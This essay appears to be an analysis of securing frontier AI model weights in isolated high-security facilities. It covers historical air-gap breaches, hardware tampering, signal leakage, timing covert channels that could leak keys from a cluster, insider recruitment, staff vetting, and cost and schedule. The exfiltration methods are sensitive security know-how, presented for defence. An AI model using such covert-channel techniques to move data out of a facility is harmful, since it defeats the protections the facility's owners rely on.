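Many products sold as "air-gapped AI" protect the customer's data more than the developer's weights. In June 2026 Palantir announced a system that lets American agencies run and adapt NVIDIA's Nemotron models on isolated machines (Mitchell, 2026, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*). Nemotron's original weights are public, so only the agencies' data and adapted models need protection. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, also argue for air-gapped models on grounds of privacy, security and control over data. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft mentions that data centres sometimes need physical air-gapping to keep training data untainted and legally compliant, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

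Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, propose a terminal that can receive data, by broadcast or through a data diode, but not send it. The terminal runs the model locally, so the user's questions can't leave over a network. Srinivasan and Vasu have applied for a patent on parts of the design. It would be a poor choice for a developer of secret models because every terminal would contain a full copy of the weights.

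### What gets across an air gap

RAND's experts thought a top-priority state operation would probably get into an air-gapped network at an ordinary company. Several methods of getting in have worked against governments that took far more care.

**Removable media.** In 2008, somebody plugged an infected flash drive into an American military laptop in the Middle East. Malware from the drive spread through classified and unclassified networks, and the Pentagon needed more than a year to clean them. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the incident in 2010. An SL5 facility would face the same risk because it must use physical media for any transfer too large for its capped links. Bringing data in through a diode would remove the need for many of these drives. The remaining drives should carry only encrypted data and have a recorded owner at every stage.

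**Tampered hardware.** In 1984 the NSA found Soviet listening devices inside 16 IBM electric typewriters at American diplomatic buildings in the Soviet Union. The typewriters had never had a network connection, but the devices sensed the movement of the typing mechanism and sent out the text by radio. Routine inspections missed them, and some had been there for about eight years before X-rays revealed them.

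A data centre has far more places to hide such a device. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 security experts, warns of tampering with cables, cooling and power systems as well as computers, and considers components made in China especially risky. Thiergart and colleagues point out that anyone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass all the other protections. They call for X-rays, electrical tests, lists of trusted manufacturers, and tests on a sample of accelerators before the laboratory accepts a delivery.

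Testing a sample is a good way to find a fault in every chip, but a poor way to find a few altered ones. If an attacker has tampered with 10 accelerators out of 100,000 and the laboratory inspects 1,000 at random, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10 percent

To reach 90 percent, it would have to inspect more than 20,000. Guarding the chips from the factory onward would probably achieve more than inspecting them on arrival, but it would also cost more and require the manufacturer's help.

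All electronic equipment gives off faint signals, which can reveal the data it is processing. During the Second World War, Bell Telephone engineers in a New York building recorded the signals from an American cipher machine across the street, about 25 metres away, and recovered roughly three-quarters of the text. According to IAPS, today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and independent researchers have trouble studying it because the designs are secret.

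The SL5 draft requires shielded cabinets for systems that process protected models, in addition to the shielded rooms. The cabinets must weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. In open air, power falls with the square of the distance, so this is roughly equivalent to moving a listener 100,000 times further away. The draft leaves open whether laboratories need the full 100 decibels.

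Shielding doesn't protect the links that have to stay open. An intruder can hide information in the timing of permitted packets, for instance by delaying some by a millisecond. At one bit per packet and 100 packets a second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in under three seconds, while half a terabyte of weights would take more than 1,200 years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that would remove timing signals, analogue signals and data hidden in packet headers. The gateway is meant for inspectors who suspect a cluster's owner of running undisclosed work. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers a similar case, in which inspectors have to add defences to a building the suspect owns. A laboratory protecting its own weights has an easier task, because it can choose the building and equipment.

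**Recruited staff.** John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985. He also recruited a friend, his brother and his son. The keys were small enough to photograph, so Walker didn't need to break into a network, and a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped him.

Isolation doesn't protect a building from open attack either. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The strikes interrupted the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. The drones destroyed equipment and didn't steal data, but a laboratory that keeps its best model in one enclave would need a second copy elsewhere to survive the loss of the building, and that copy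 would need the same protection.

### Whether private vetting is enough

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the candidate and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Some staff must report foreign contacts and travel, and those at the highest level accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

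Only people at the highest level may enter the shielded rooms without an escort, and at least two of them have to be present. Since all the terminals are in these rooms, an ordinary researcher would need either an escort or the clearance of a weight custodian. If one escort could watch five people, a laboratory with 200 researchers at work would need 40 escorts. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a revised control, refers only to unescorted access to weight enclaves, so the group may be relaxing the escort rule, which would make the network much easier to staff.

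A company can use only sources lawfully open to it, so it can't search intelligence files for a candidate's name. State laws, including those of California and Illinois, may limit how closely it can monitor employees. The draft also lists an unresolved question, how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, which is a serious gap in a field that hires from all over the world.

The SL5 Task Force is therefore developing two options. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff under its own powers. This would give the strongest assurance but might require new laws. The other is the five-level private scheme. A company could introduce this alone, but it would work much better if the government shared information. Nevo also expects that better screening may need changes to employment law, and cites the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

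Government vetting would help, but Walker had a government clearance when he began spying. Requiring two people to authorise any operation on the weights probably adds more protection than a deeper background check, because it still works when the check has missed someone.

### Time, money and distance

A facility of this kind takes years to prepare. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The six-month target is realistic only if the shielded buildings already exist, the staff have been vetted and the accelerators have the necessary features. IAPS points out that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start than to add later, and that the data centres now under construction are not on course to withstand advanced state attacks.

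The schedule may also be too slow to serve its purpose. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei's estimate in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the taskforce, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive after AI research has become automated.

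Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks they are unlikely to be built without government support. In this plan, the government would own the facilities and run them with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Companies have little reason to pay for them on their own, because a competitor that spends less on security can release its models sooner.

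Keeping each enclave in one facility conflicts with training a model across several data centres, as companies now sometimes do with their largest models. A courier carrying 2 terabytes a day would move as much data as a constant 185 Mb/s connection, but sites that normally exchange updates every ten seconds would go from 8,640 exchanges a day to one. Researchers would need training methods that let each site work alone for much longer, or a single site large enough for the whole run.

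Thiergart and colleagues might relax this rule if someone showed that long-distance links are safe against a leading state, but they don't know whether even several encryptors in a row would be enough. An attacker can record the encrypted traffic and wait for a weakness to appear. Taking over the encryptors would be worse, because it would give the attacker a connection into a network that is supposed to have none. The enclave's own boundary would still separate the attacker from the weights, but not from the laboratory's code and research results. If the links can't be made safe, the outer network would also have to shrink to a single site, and researchers would have to move to where the data centre is.
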